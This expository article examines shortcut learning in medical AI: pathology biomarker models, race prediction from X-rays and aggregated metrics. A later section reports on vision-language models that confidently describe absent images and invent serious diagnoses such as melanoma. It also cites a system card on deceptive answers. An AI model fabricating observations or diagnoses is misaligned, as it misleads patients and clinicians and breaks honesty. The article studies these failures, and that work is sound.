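The journal published the reviewers' exchange with Dawood's team. One reviewer asked whether the problem lay in the particular models. The team had used two common designs, and in response it added two models built on TITAN, a large network that others had trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports. The team trained these models on endometrial tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, to predict mutations in the gene TP53, and tested them on a second collection, CPTAC. One model predicted TP53 mutations alone and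 the other predicted several biomarkers at once.

| | Atlas, all tumours | Atlas, high grade only | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TP53 alone** | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| **Several biomarkers** | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

In the Atlas, performance drops only modestly when the test is restricted to high-grade tumours, which on its own might suggest that the models mostly detect something other than grade. Performance drops more when the models are tested on a different collection, and the last column shows that little predictive performance remains.

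For another TP53 model, the AUC among high-grade tumours fell from 0.70 in the Atlas to 0.36 in CPTAC. An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing, because the model tended to rank tumours without the mutation above those with it. Dawood attributes the drop to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the Atlas but less frequent in CPTAC. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because both AUCs come from high-grade tumours only, and a difference between grades can't directly change the ranking within one grade. The model may have relied on something else that correlates with grade, or CPTAC may have had too few high-grade tumours for a reliable AUC.

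Another reviewer suspected that differences between the patient populations, rather than between the tumours, explained the results. Dawood's team found that breast cancer patients with and without a given biomarker were similar in age but differed much more in tumour grade. When they repeated the analysis for 717 White patients, the AUC for predicting the oestrogen receptor, which shows whether a breast tumour responds to the hormone, was 0.85 for the whole group and 0.66 for tumours of the lowest grade. This makes race an unlikely explanation for the drop, though it doesn't rule out other differences between hospitals.

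The team also trained separate models for each grade of breast cancer. The AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 for all tumours to about 0.73. Some of this drop may be because each model had fewer training examples.

Stratifying by grade has a more basic problem. Suppose a mutation makes tumours grow in a more disorderly way, and pathologists therefore give them a higher grade. The disorder is then a real effect of the mutation, and a model that uses it is not relying on a shortcut. Comparing only tumours of the same grade removes much of this effect along with any shortcut, so the AUC would fall even if the model had used no shortcut. This objection is weaker for BRAF and MSI, because a doctor needs to know about each of them separately, whatever the biological link.

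Even a model that uses no shortcut is useful only if it adds to what the pathologist already knows. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, the AI systems scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for a prediction from the tumour's grade alone. The university calls these accuracy scores, but they are probably AUCs, the measure used in the study. Pathologists assess the grade anyway, so for these biomarkers the system adds only about five points. The COVID-19 audio model did even worse by this standard, since asking people about their symptoms worked better than analysing recordings of their voices.

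Dawood and colleagues still see a role for the models in triage, where a model picks out patients for a molecular test that gives the actual answer, and in research on old samples with too little tissue left to test. When a reviewer asked why a doctor would accept a prediction that is 90% accurate when the direct test is available, Dawood agreed that at present the models should not replace the test. Errors matter less in triage because the test corrects false alarms, but it can't correct misses if the patients the model passes over are never tested. A BRAF model that works by detecting MSI would mainly miss patients with a BRAF mutation and no MSI, so even for triage one would want to see the scores for each group.

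### When a drop has several possible causes

In most studies, researchers can't rearrange the data as Zech and colleagues did, so the reason for a lower external score remains unclear. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, lists differences in staining, scanners, image compression, slice thickness and patients. Any of these can lower the score of even a model that relies entirely on the tumour. A blurrier scanner, for example, may hide the relevant cells. A model may also rely on cues from the hospital. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* reports that models can easily identify which institution submitted a slide and end up using this to predict patients' outcomes.

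Differences in labeling can also make a model appear to fail. Laboratories test for MSI in several ways that don't always agree. The review describes a study by Nowak and colleagues in which a model's apparent errors may have reflected a real biological difference between two such tests. If so, the model would score lower at the second hospital even though its predictions were no worse. Zech and colleagues had a similar problem, because their software counted an X-ray from Mount Sinai as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, while the labels from the other hospitals were stricter.

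### The best model on average

Each external test so far has produced a single score for all the new patients. Suppose model A is right for 95% of 800 patients at a new hospital but only 50% of the other 200, while model B is right for 80% of both groups. Overall, A is right for 860 patients and B for 800, so the hospital would choose A, even though it is much worse for the group of 200.

When researchers compare many models, those that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this pattern can result from averaging over very different cases. This weakens a common argument that shortcuts are rare in practice, which is that if the best models owed their lead to shortcuts,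 they would be expected to lose it in a new setting.

To find the hidden failures, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ran them on data from another. An algorithm called OODSelect then searched the new data for cases on which the models that scored best in the first setting did worst. Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data, depending on the task. Some chest X-ray models that improved at diagnosis overall got worse for patients with an enlarged heart or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

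The upper figure is arithmetically possible because a model that does worse than another on three quarters of the patients can still do better overall if its average lead on the remaining quarter is more than three times its average deficit on the rest. A hospital might even accept that trade if the deficit were small and the model did better on the sickest patients.

OODSelect looks for reversals, so it is likely to find some by chance, and a few such patients would be weak evidence. The researchers tried to separate the reversals from cases that are hard for every model, and they report that the cases they found share recognisable features. That makes chance a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't establish which cue misled the models.

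OODSelect is useful mainly because nobody has to guess the right group beforehand. It starts from the patients for whom the models fail, and researchers then have to work out what those patients share. By contrast, Dawood's team could stratify by MSI only because laboratories had tested for it.

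## Implausible predictions that survived testing

Networks trained to predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray lose very little accuracy at new hospitals, although radiologists cannot tell race from these images and most assume it is close to impossible. By contrast, networks trained to detect pneumonia, which radiologists look for on chest X-rays every day, lost much of their accuracy at new hospitals.

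### Race from a chest X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks on three large collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The team left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded that category differently, and some smaller groups for lack of data. They treat race as a social category, which makes the networks' success even more surprising, since there is no obvious reason for a social category to show up in a chest X-ray.

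On new patients from the same collection, the AUC for each race against the other two was between 0.97 and 0.99. The team then tested each network on the two collections it had not seen, and the AUC across these six transfers ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. It was lowest for Asian patients in Atlanta, who made up less than 4% of the patients there. The three populations are quite different. Black patients made up 5% of patients at Stanford, 17% in Boston and 47% in Atlanta.

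Networks also predicted race from other kinds of image, though less accurately. The AUC for distinguishing Black from White patients was 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources), 0.91 on neck X-rays, 0.87 on hand X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. Only the CT network was tested on images from other sources, so the last three figures are weaker evidence.

Each chest X-ray network learned from one collection, and that collection's quirks would have been useless on another, so the networks could not have produced their results merely by recognising the hospital, as the pneumonia network at Mount Sinai did. Gichoya and colleagues also report that the predictions remained accurate when they trained networks on images from a single hospital site or a single type of machine.

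In an earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues were less successful at predicting race from chest X-rays. Their network got an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. They had first trained it on the Boston and Stanford images and then adjusted only its final layers to their own hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that this procedure hurt the performance, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

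### The obvious explanations

The team suspected several confounders and could test them in two ways. One was to predict race from the suspected confounder alone, without any image. If those predictions were poor, the confounder as recorded couldn't explain much of the result. The other was to run a stratified test or use images with the suspected cue removed.

| Suspected cue | AUC from the cue alone | AUC from images, with the cue held fixed or removed |
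|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Breast density | 0.54 (0.61 with age) | 0.76–0.84 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | not tested | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 | not tested |

The 0.76–0.84 range for mammograms comes from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper. The 0.91–0.95 range is for patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

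The team also considered whether poverty, stress and worse medical care might cause physical changes that a network could detect. These changes should build up over a lifetime, so race should be easier to predict in older patients. But Banerjee and colleagues found that it was no easier, reporting an AUC of 0.95 both for Black patients under 20 and for those between 60 and 80, though the younger group had only 43 test images.

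These tests are good but not conclusive. Body-mass index is one number, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, so build may matter more than the AUC of 0.55 suggests. Similarly, the team's diagnoses were 14 yes-or-no labels that leave out how severe a disease was. To remove bone density, the team capped the brightness of the image at 60%, but they could not check how much bone was still visible. When they trained a network on data in which disease was equally common in each group, the AUC was only 0.75, which the article's main text does not discuss. Balancing the data may have left too few images to train on, or disease may matter more than the other tests imply.

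### Filtered, shrunken and cropped images

If no recorded trait explains the predictions, researchers can still test where in the image the information is. Gichoya and colleagues trained and tested new networks on filtered copies of the Boston X-rays. One filter removed the fine texture, and the AUC stayed high until the images were badly blurred. Another removed the broad shapes and kept the texture, and the AUC stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

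Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels made almost no difference, with the AUC still above 0.95. At 4 by 4 pixels, where the image shows only roughly how bright each part of the picture is, the AUC was between 0.63 and 0.66. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that John Burns, a member of the team, and colleagues later predicted race using only the number of pixels of each shade of grey in an X-ray. Brightness can depend on both the patient's build and how the technician set the machine.

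The team then divided each image into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91, which rules out dependence on a marker in the corner like the metal tokens in the pneumonia study. Training on only one square gave 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.75 at the sides and 0.60 in the centre of the bottom row. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed (0.85 to 0.87) than on images of the lungs alone (0.68 to 0.74).

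The information is nearly everywhere in the image, at every level of detail. Its source could be biological or technical, because a difference in scanners or exposure affects the whole image, just as a difference in bodies might. For example, Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most of the 49 regions of an X-ray.

The study rules out a quirk of one hospital, a label in the corner, and the common medical traits as hospitals record them, but it leaves open what the networks use. The chest X-rays all came from American academic hospitals. If these hospitals tend to X-ray patients of different races in different ways, a network could learn those differences in Boston and use them successfully in Atlanta. DeGrave and colleagues warned of this problem, a confounder that the new hospital shares with the old one.

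### How the hospital takes the picture

Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely because Boston and Stanford had imaged all patients in the same locations and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". William Lotter tested this in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). According to Sutariya and Petersen, he found that technical settings contribute a great deal, especially the view, which is the direction from which the X-ray passes through the body. Patients who can stand usually get a different view from those who have to stay in bed. If one racial group has more of its X-rays taken in bed, the view helps predict race, even if everyone goes to the same department.

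Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, looked for the cues that let networks predict race from X-rays, using an AI system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. They trained a network on 15,000 images to predict race, selected the patients it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and had the system compare the two groups' X-rays. The differences it listed were mostly procedural, such as the position of an implanted port's tip or the depth of a breathing tube. Seven of the top ten differences for Asian patients described normal findings, while none did for White patients. The researchers conclude that the cues are largely not biological.

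That conclusion seems too strong. Their network was right about 75% of the time, far below the performance that needs explaining. Their system is built to produce the kind of description found in radiology reports, so it would probably miss a faint texture that radiologists have no word for. Its top suggestion was right 47% of the time on a benchmark with known answers. Medical devices can't be the main cue, because Gichoya's team could barely predict race from 14 labels that included "support devices".

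### Hearts

The most direct challenge came from *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022). Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained networks on 99,909 ultrasound videos of the heart from Stanford and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

| Prediction | New patients at Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
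| Age (average error) | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |
| Race (AUC) | 0.71–0.74 | 0.63–0.71 |

The networks predicted sex and age fairly well on data from outside the hospital where they were trained, but predicted race poorly even on that hospital's own data. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart predicted race less accurately, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.60. A list of the patients' other illnesses, without video, distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62.

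Duffy and colleagues then built training sets in which sex was a confounder for race. When half of the White patients and half of the others were men, the AUC for race was 0.57. As they raised the share of men among the White patients and lowered it among the others, the AUC rose towards 0.85, about the same as the AUC for predicting sex. Doing the same with age had a similar effect. When they varied the racial mix instead, the AUC for sex and age stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, which suggests that the networks were detecting sex and age directly.

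This proves that a confounder can make race look predictable, but it took an extreme imbalance to do it. Suppose a network uses one yes-or-no cue, which is present in a share $p$ of one group and a share $q$ of the other. If ties count as half, its AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men. Knowing each patient's sex would therefore give an AUC of 0.52 for telling the two groups apart. To reach the 0.97 typical of the chest X-rays, a yes-or-no cue like sex would have to be present in, say, 97% of one group and 3% of the other, and someone would presumably have noticed such a large difference.

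Many weak cues could combine to give an accurate prediction. If each cue gave an AUC of 0.60 alone, and the cues were independent with normally distributed scores, about 55 of them would together reach 0.97. Gichoya and colleagues allow for a similar explanation when they write that a combination of features could be partly responsible. An ultrasound of the heart may contain fewer such cues than an X-ray of the whole chest.

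In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White UK Biobank volunteers, matched for age and sex and all scanned on the same machine in Cheadle, England. A network identified race with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy dropped to 55.4% when they cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was still 91.3% when they blurred the heart and kept everything else. The useful information was therefore mostly outside the heart, and the researchers point to the fat under the skin and to distortions that arise during scanning.

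Everyone went through the same scanner, so differences between hospitals or manufacturers can't explain this. However, the White volunteers happened to be scanned in earlier years on average, and the scanning procedure may have changed slightly over time. Lee and colleagues repeated another part of their work with the years matched, but do not report doing so for the race predictions. They do report that matching for body-mass index reduced the accuracy of those predictions to 55.4%. If that figure is correct, body fat explains nearly all of the accuracy in these scans, unlike in the chest X-rays, where race remained easy to predict among people of similar body-mass index. But the figure is identical to the one for cropped hearts, so the test would be worth repeating.

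*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race even from vital signs alone. The X-ray result most likely reflects a mixture of body composition and the way hospitals take the images, in proportions that nobody has measured. The pattern is real in American hospital data, but it may well be weaker in countries with different populations and practices.

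### Why a sound inference can look strange

For sex from photographs of the retina, researchers have got further. A simple model that used only measured differences between men's and women's retinas reached an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.93 for the network described at the start. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the network also uses something that nobody has named yet. (The evidence on sex from photographs of the iris is much shakier, partly because of make-up.)

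Eye doctors had never needed to determine a patient's sex from the retina, because they could see the patient. Heart specialists likewise don't use ultrasound to estimate age, although Duffy and colleagues note that age-related changes in the heart are well documented. An inference looks implausible when it goes beyond what experts know, and experts mostly learn what their work requires. Implausibility is therefore a good reason to test an inference, but weak evidence that the inference is spurious.

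Experts sometimes miss something important. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) mentions a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays. The network offered a way to reduce racial differences in pain that doctors had been unable to explain.

### A real signal in the wrong place

A network that can recognise race might use it when diagnosing disease. Glocker and colleagues report that, in the Boston collection, 27% of the X-rays of White patients and 16% of those of Black patients were labelled with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. These percentages correspond to odds of 0.37 and 0.19. A network that made full use of this difference would need evidence almost twice as strong from a Black patient's image to give the same score.

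On average, that adjustment would make predictions slightly more accurate in Boston. At Stanford, the shares were 41% and 33%, so the same adjustment would be too large. The networks can recognise race at both sites, but the link between race and disease differs by site and may depend on who gets an X-ray and when. At either site, the adjustment would make the networks more likely to miss an effusion in a Black patient, and the radiologist checking the result could not see that race had played a part.

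It is harder to establish whether diagnostic networks do this. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained only to detect disease, then trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal features. The new layer's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.77 for race and 0.93 for sex in a similar test.

Glocker and colleagues object that such a test can't show what the network uses for its diagnoses. They imagine a set of coloured shapes described by two measurements. Colour may depend on one combination of the measurements and shape on another, so that a system built to sort by colour contains all the information needed to sort by shape but doesn't use shape at all. Sutariya and Petersen add that in Glocker's work the disease networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs.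 That makes it doubtful that training the networks to diagnose made them rely much on race.

MIT News (2024) reports a study in which the models that were best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, and some other property of the models may explain both. Glocker and colleagues found that such gaps shrink but do not vanish when the groups in the test set have comparable ages and disease rates.

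The same worry now extends to models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. SciTechDaily describes a Harvard Medical School study of four such models, published in December 2025. Pathologists consider it impossible to tell a patient's demographics from a slide, but the models could extract this information, and their accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Some gaps remained even where the groups had supplied similar numbers of slides. The researchers suggest that the models rely partly on traces of mutations that are more common in some groups. Those traces would be a real biological signal but a bad basis for diagnosing people who lack the mutations. Models can also recognise which institution a slide came from, and institutions serve different populations, so part of the demographic signal may only reflect the institution.

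The Harvard team retrained the models to give more weight to differences between cancers and less to differences between demographic groups, and the gaps shrank by about 88%. Simpler measures have had less effect. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs, the AUC for recognising race from a disease network's features fell from 0.62 to 0.59 at an outside hospital, but did not fall on images from the original hospital. Diagnosis was about as good as before. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.57 at the outside hospital, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

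### A conclusion that anyone can check

In mathematics, a strange conclusion can be much easier to deal with. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that move points around using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x,\; y + x^2)$$

has an inverse of the same kind, which subtracts $x^2$ again. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. In this example it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse of this kind.

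Mathematicians tried for decades to prove the Jacobian conjecture. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

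Verifying a counterexample of this kind takes two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant, which is routine algebra, and confirm that it is constant. The second is to confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to more than three dimensions. Neither step depends on how Fable arrived at the formula, what it was trained on, or whether it had picked up some odd habit.

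A prediction of race from an X-ray can also be checked by asking the patient, which is how Gichoya's team calculated their scores. But each answer checks only one prediction, whereas the counterexample permanently refutes the conjecture. A network that has been right about thousands of patients in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta could still fail at a hospital that positions its patients differently.

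## Experiments that remove the evidence or the suspected cue

To find out what in an X-ray the networks use to predict race, researchers have to change the input, as Gichoya and colleagues did when they blacked out parts of the chest. Accurate predictions in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, or at more hospitals, would not show this.

In an input removal test, researchers hide the part of the input that should carry the answer, such as the lungs in an X-ray for pneumonia. If the model is still accurate, it didn't need the lungs to get those answers right. Researchers can also keep the evidence and remove a suspected cue, such as the background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings. If accuracy then falls, the model was using the cue, provided the removal didn't damage anything else.

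The opposite results are harder to interpret. If a model does worse when the lungs are blacked out, it may have been using them, or it may just do badly on images with a large black area in the middle. A model that does equally well without the suspected cue may never have used it, or it may be using another cue in its place.

The conclusion also depends on whether the researchers retrain the model. If a model trained on ordinary X-rays still detects pneumonia when the lungs are hidden, that model can use something outside the lungs. If a new model trained on X-rays without lungs succeeds, the images contain usable information outside the lungs, but the original model may never have relied on it.

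### Questions about images that nobody attached

The most thorough way to hide the evidence is to leave out the whole image. This is easy with vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues put together 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, with ten questions in each of 20 categories. They sent the questions to leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no picture and no hint that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described a picture more than 60% of the time instead of correctly pointing out that there was none. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. One reply gave a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd, and another gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue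 on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The 60% figure depends a good deal on the set-up. When the researchers added a common instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' public chat interfaces than in their developer APIs, but this difference disappeared when the question began with a line stating that there was one attachment.

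The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with nothing attached. It often replied that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but more of its answers overall named a disease. These included heart attacks that need treatment within hours, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The test covered only one model, and the prompt falsely stated that there was an attachment. The bias toward disease probably reflects what people write about, since few people discuss a mole that turned out to be fine. Whatever the cause, a patient whose upload failed could receive a baseless diagnosis of a serious disease.

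### What the scores show about benchmarks

Developers usually use benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers, to measure how well a model understands images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for medical ones.

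These percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. It would still get about 50% right, or 62.5% of its original accuracy, even though the questions are impossible to answer without the images. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

The researchers also report the accuracy of three of the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each cell in this table gives the accuracy without images, then the accuracy with them.

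| | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| **MedXpertQA-MM** (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| **MMMU-Pro** (university subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Every score without images is well above guessing, so the text of the questions gives away many answers. But Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy without images, and on the first two benchmarks it gained more from the images than it scored without them. This doesn't fit the researchers' statement that the score without images was larger than the gain from images in every case they tested. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three models with images and the worst without them. If its lead came from exploiting the text, it would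 probably have led without images too.

The most quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it further on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, with the images removed. On a held-back test set, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers beforehand.

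Unlike the radiologists, the text-only model had studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could have learned, for example, which kinds of wrong answer the question writers tended to offer. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, quotes the result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". The benchmark is flawed, since it should not be possible to come first on a test of reading X-rays without seeing any. But the result is not evidence that the other models ignore the images, because the winning model was built without access to them.

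Benchmark designers have long tried to remove questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this catches too few of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess than when given the same questions with no mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, guessing was worse in 23 subject categories, better in 5 and equal in 2. The researchers suggest that a model which proceeds as if it had an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, which may have affected the score. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the benchmark, or some of its questions, in training.

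The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. But if three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1-(4/5)^3 \approx 49\%$ of the questions, so B-Clean would discard nearly half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tries to separate luck from knowledge by counting a correct answer as chance if the model gave no option a probability of at least 65%.

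B-Clean also leaves an unusual set of questions. On the MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, slightly below chance. A likely reason is that B-Clean keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which puts a model that sensibly combines the wording with the picture at a disadvantage. The researchers warn against treating these scores as absolute. Stronger models can also find clues that the filtering models missed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a similar cleaning of a legal exam, in which models saw only the answer options. After cleaning, the model used as the filter got 20.4% right, below chance, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the cleaning, got 51.5%.

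### What models do with an image they have

Testing a model without images can't show whether it uses an image when given one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't reveal this either, since an answer based on the wording can look just like one based on the image. The written reasoning doesn't reveal it, because it describes visual details in both cases.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question and swapped the X-ray. For a question such as whether the patient has pneumonia, they substituted another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. They then counted how many of each model's originally correct answers changed. Ideally, none would change after the first kind of swap and all would change after the second.

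| | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| **Mistral-Small-4-119B** | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| **LLaVA-Med-7B** | 0% | 0% |

The first three models use the X-ray, though not very well. Mistral's answers change about as often when the correct answer stays the same as when it changes, so the model responds to the image but gets little information about the disease from it. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question.

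These differences would have been hard to find by removing the image. Without an X-ray, Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers, even though the swaps show that it uses the image, and Gemma declined to answer any of the questions about whether a disease was present. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, all three models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered, and so were marked correct wherever "no" was the right answer. Accuracy after the image is removed therefore depends partly on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

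The mix of questions can also let a model score well without seeing the image. A text-only medical model scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, more than Mistral or LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions about diseases that were present, where always answering yes would have scored 100%. On questions that require the X-ray, Gemma scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model when yes and no cases were weighted equally.

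The researchers also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the disease. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers. Some of those changes could have come from the black patch itself, so the researchers also covered an equally large area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position in the other half of the chest. This changed 9.6% of the correct answers. The difference, about 20 percentage points, seems to come from hiding the disease.

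These models are all free to download and are not the strongest available. On 200 of the cases, they scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. The leading commercial models may use images much better. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and Asadi told Live Science that they are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*).

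### Later models and attempted cures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on a benchmark of chart questions with all the charts removed. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode did so 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with something essential missing and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. But Asadi and colleagues later found that versions of GPT-5, like other models, described absent pictures most of the time. The two tests used different questions and scoring, but the training may also have generalised poorly to other kinds of image.

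In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested three newer models. Each prompt gave the patient's age, sex and race and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan or picture of a mole, but no image was attached. Vohra tried each of the 36 combinations 100 times. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations and Claude Opus 4.7 for 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only rarely.

The models had no scan to diagnose, and the diagnoses they invented varied with the description of the patient. Given a description of a 32-year-old Black man or woman and a chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of attempts. Given a description of a 65-year-old white man and a "skin mole", Claude named melanoma in 94%. Both diseases are more common in these groups, and Vohra notes that the experiment can't distinguish prejudice from a correct estimate of how common a disease is.

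When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4's behavior did not change. A test with only one wording could therefore have made Claude look either terrible or perfect. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its text that the image was missing but still named a disease in the form it had to fill in. A doctor reading the text would probably notice, but hospital software that reads only the form would record a melanoma. The form's diagnosis field may have made matters worse, although the model could leave it empty. The prompt again stated that an image was attached.

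*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes mirages to training examples that come with a valid image and so don't show a model what to do without one. The paper proposes retraining models to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones, and to decline when the image doesn't fit. Across ten models, this reduced the mirage rate on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones occurred with a wrong image of the right kind, such as somebody else's chest X-ray. The retrained models also refused some questions that had a valid image, which is annoying for users but much less dangerous.

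### Hidden lungs and hidden eyes

Removing part of an image is harder than removing all of it, because researchers must decide where the evidence ends. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, to train networks to detect five chest conditions. They trained some networks on whole images and others on images showing only the lungs or everything except the lungs. The cuts followed either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

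Networks trained on X-rays with the whole rectangle blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60 and 0.72. The networks can probably infer some of those details from the edges of the picture, but they seem to have used other information too. For fluid, some of that information may be legitimate evidence, because fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the rectangle. This explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs themselves.

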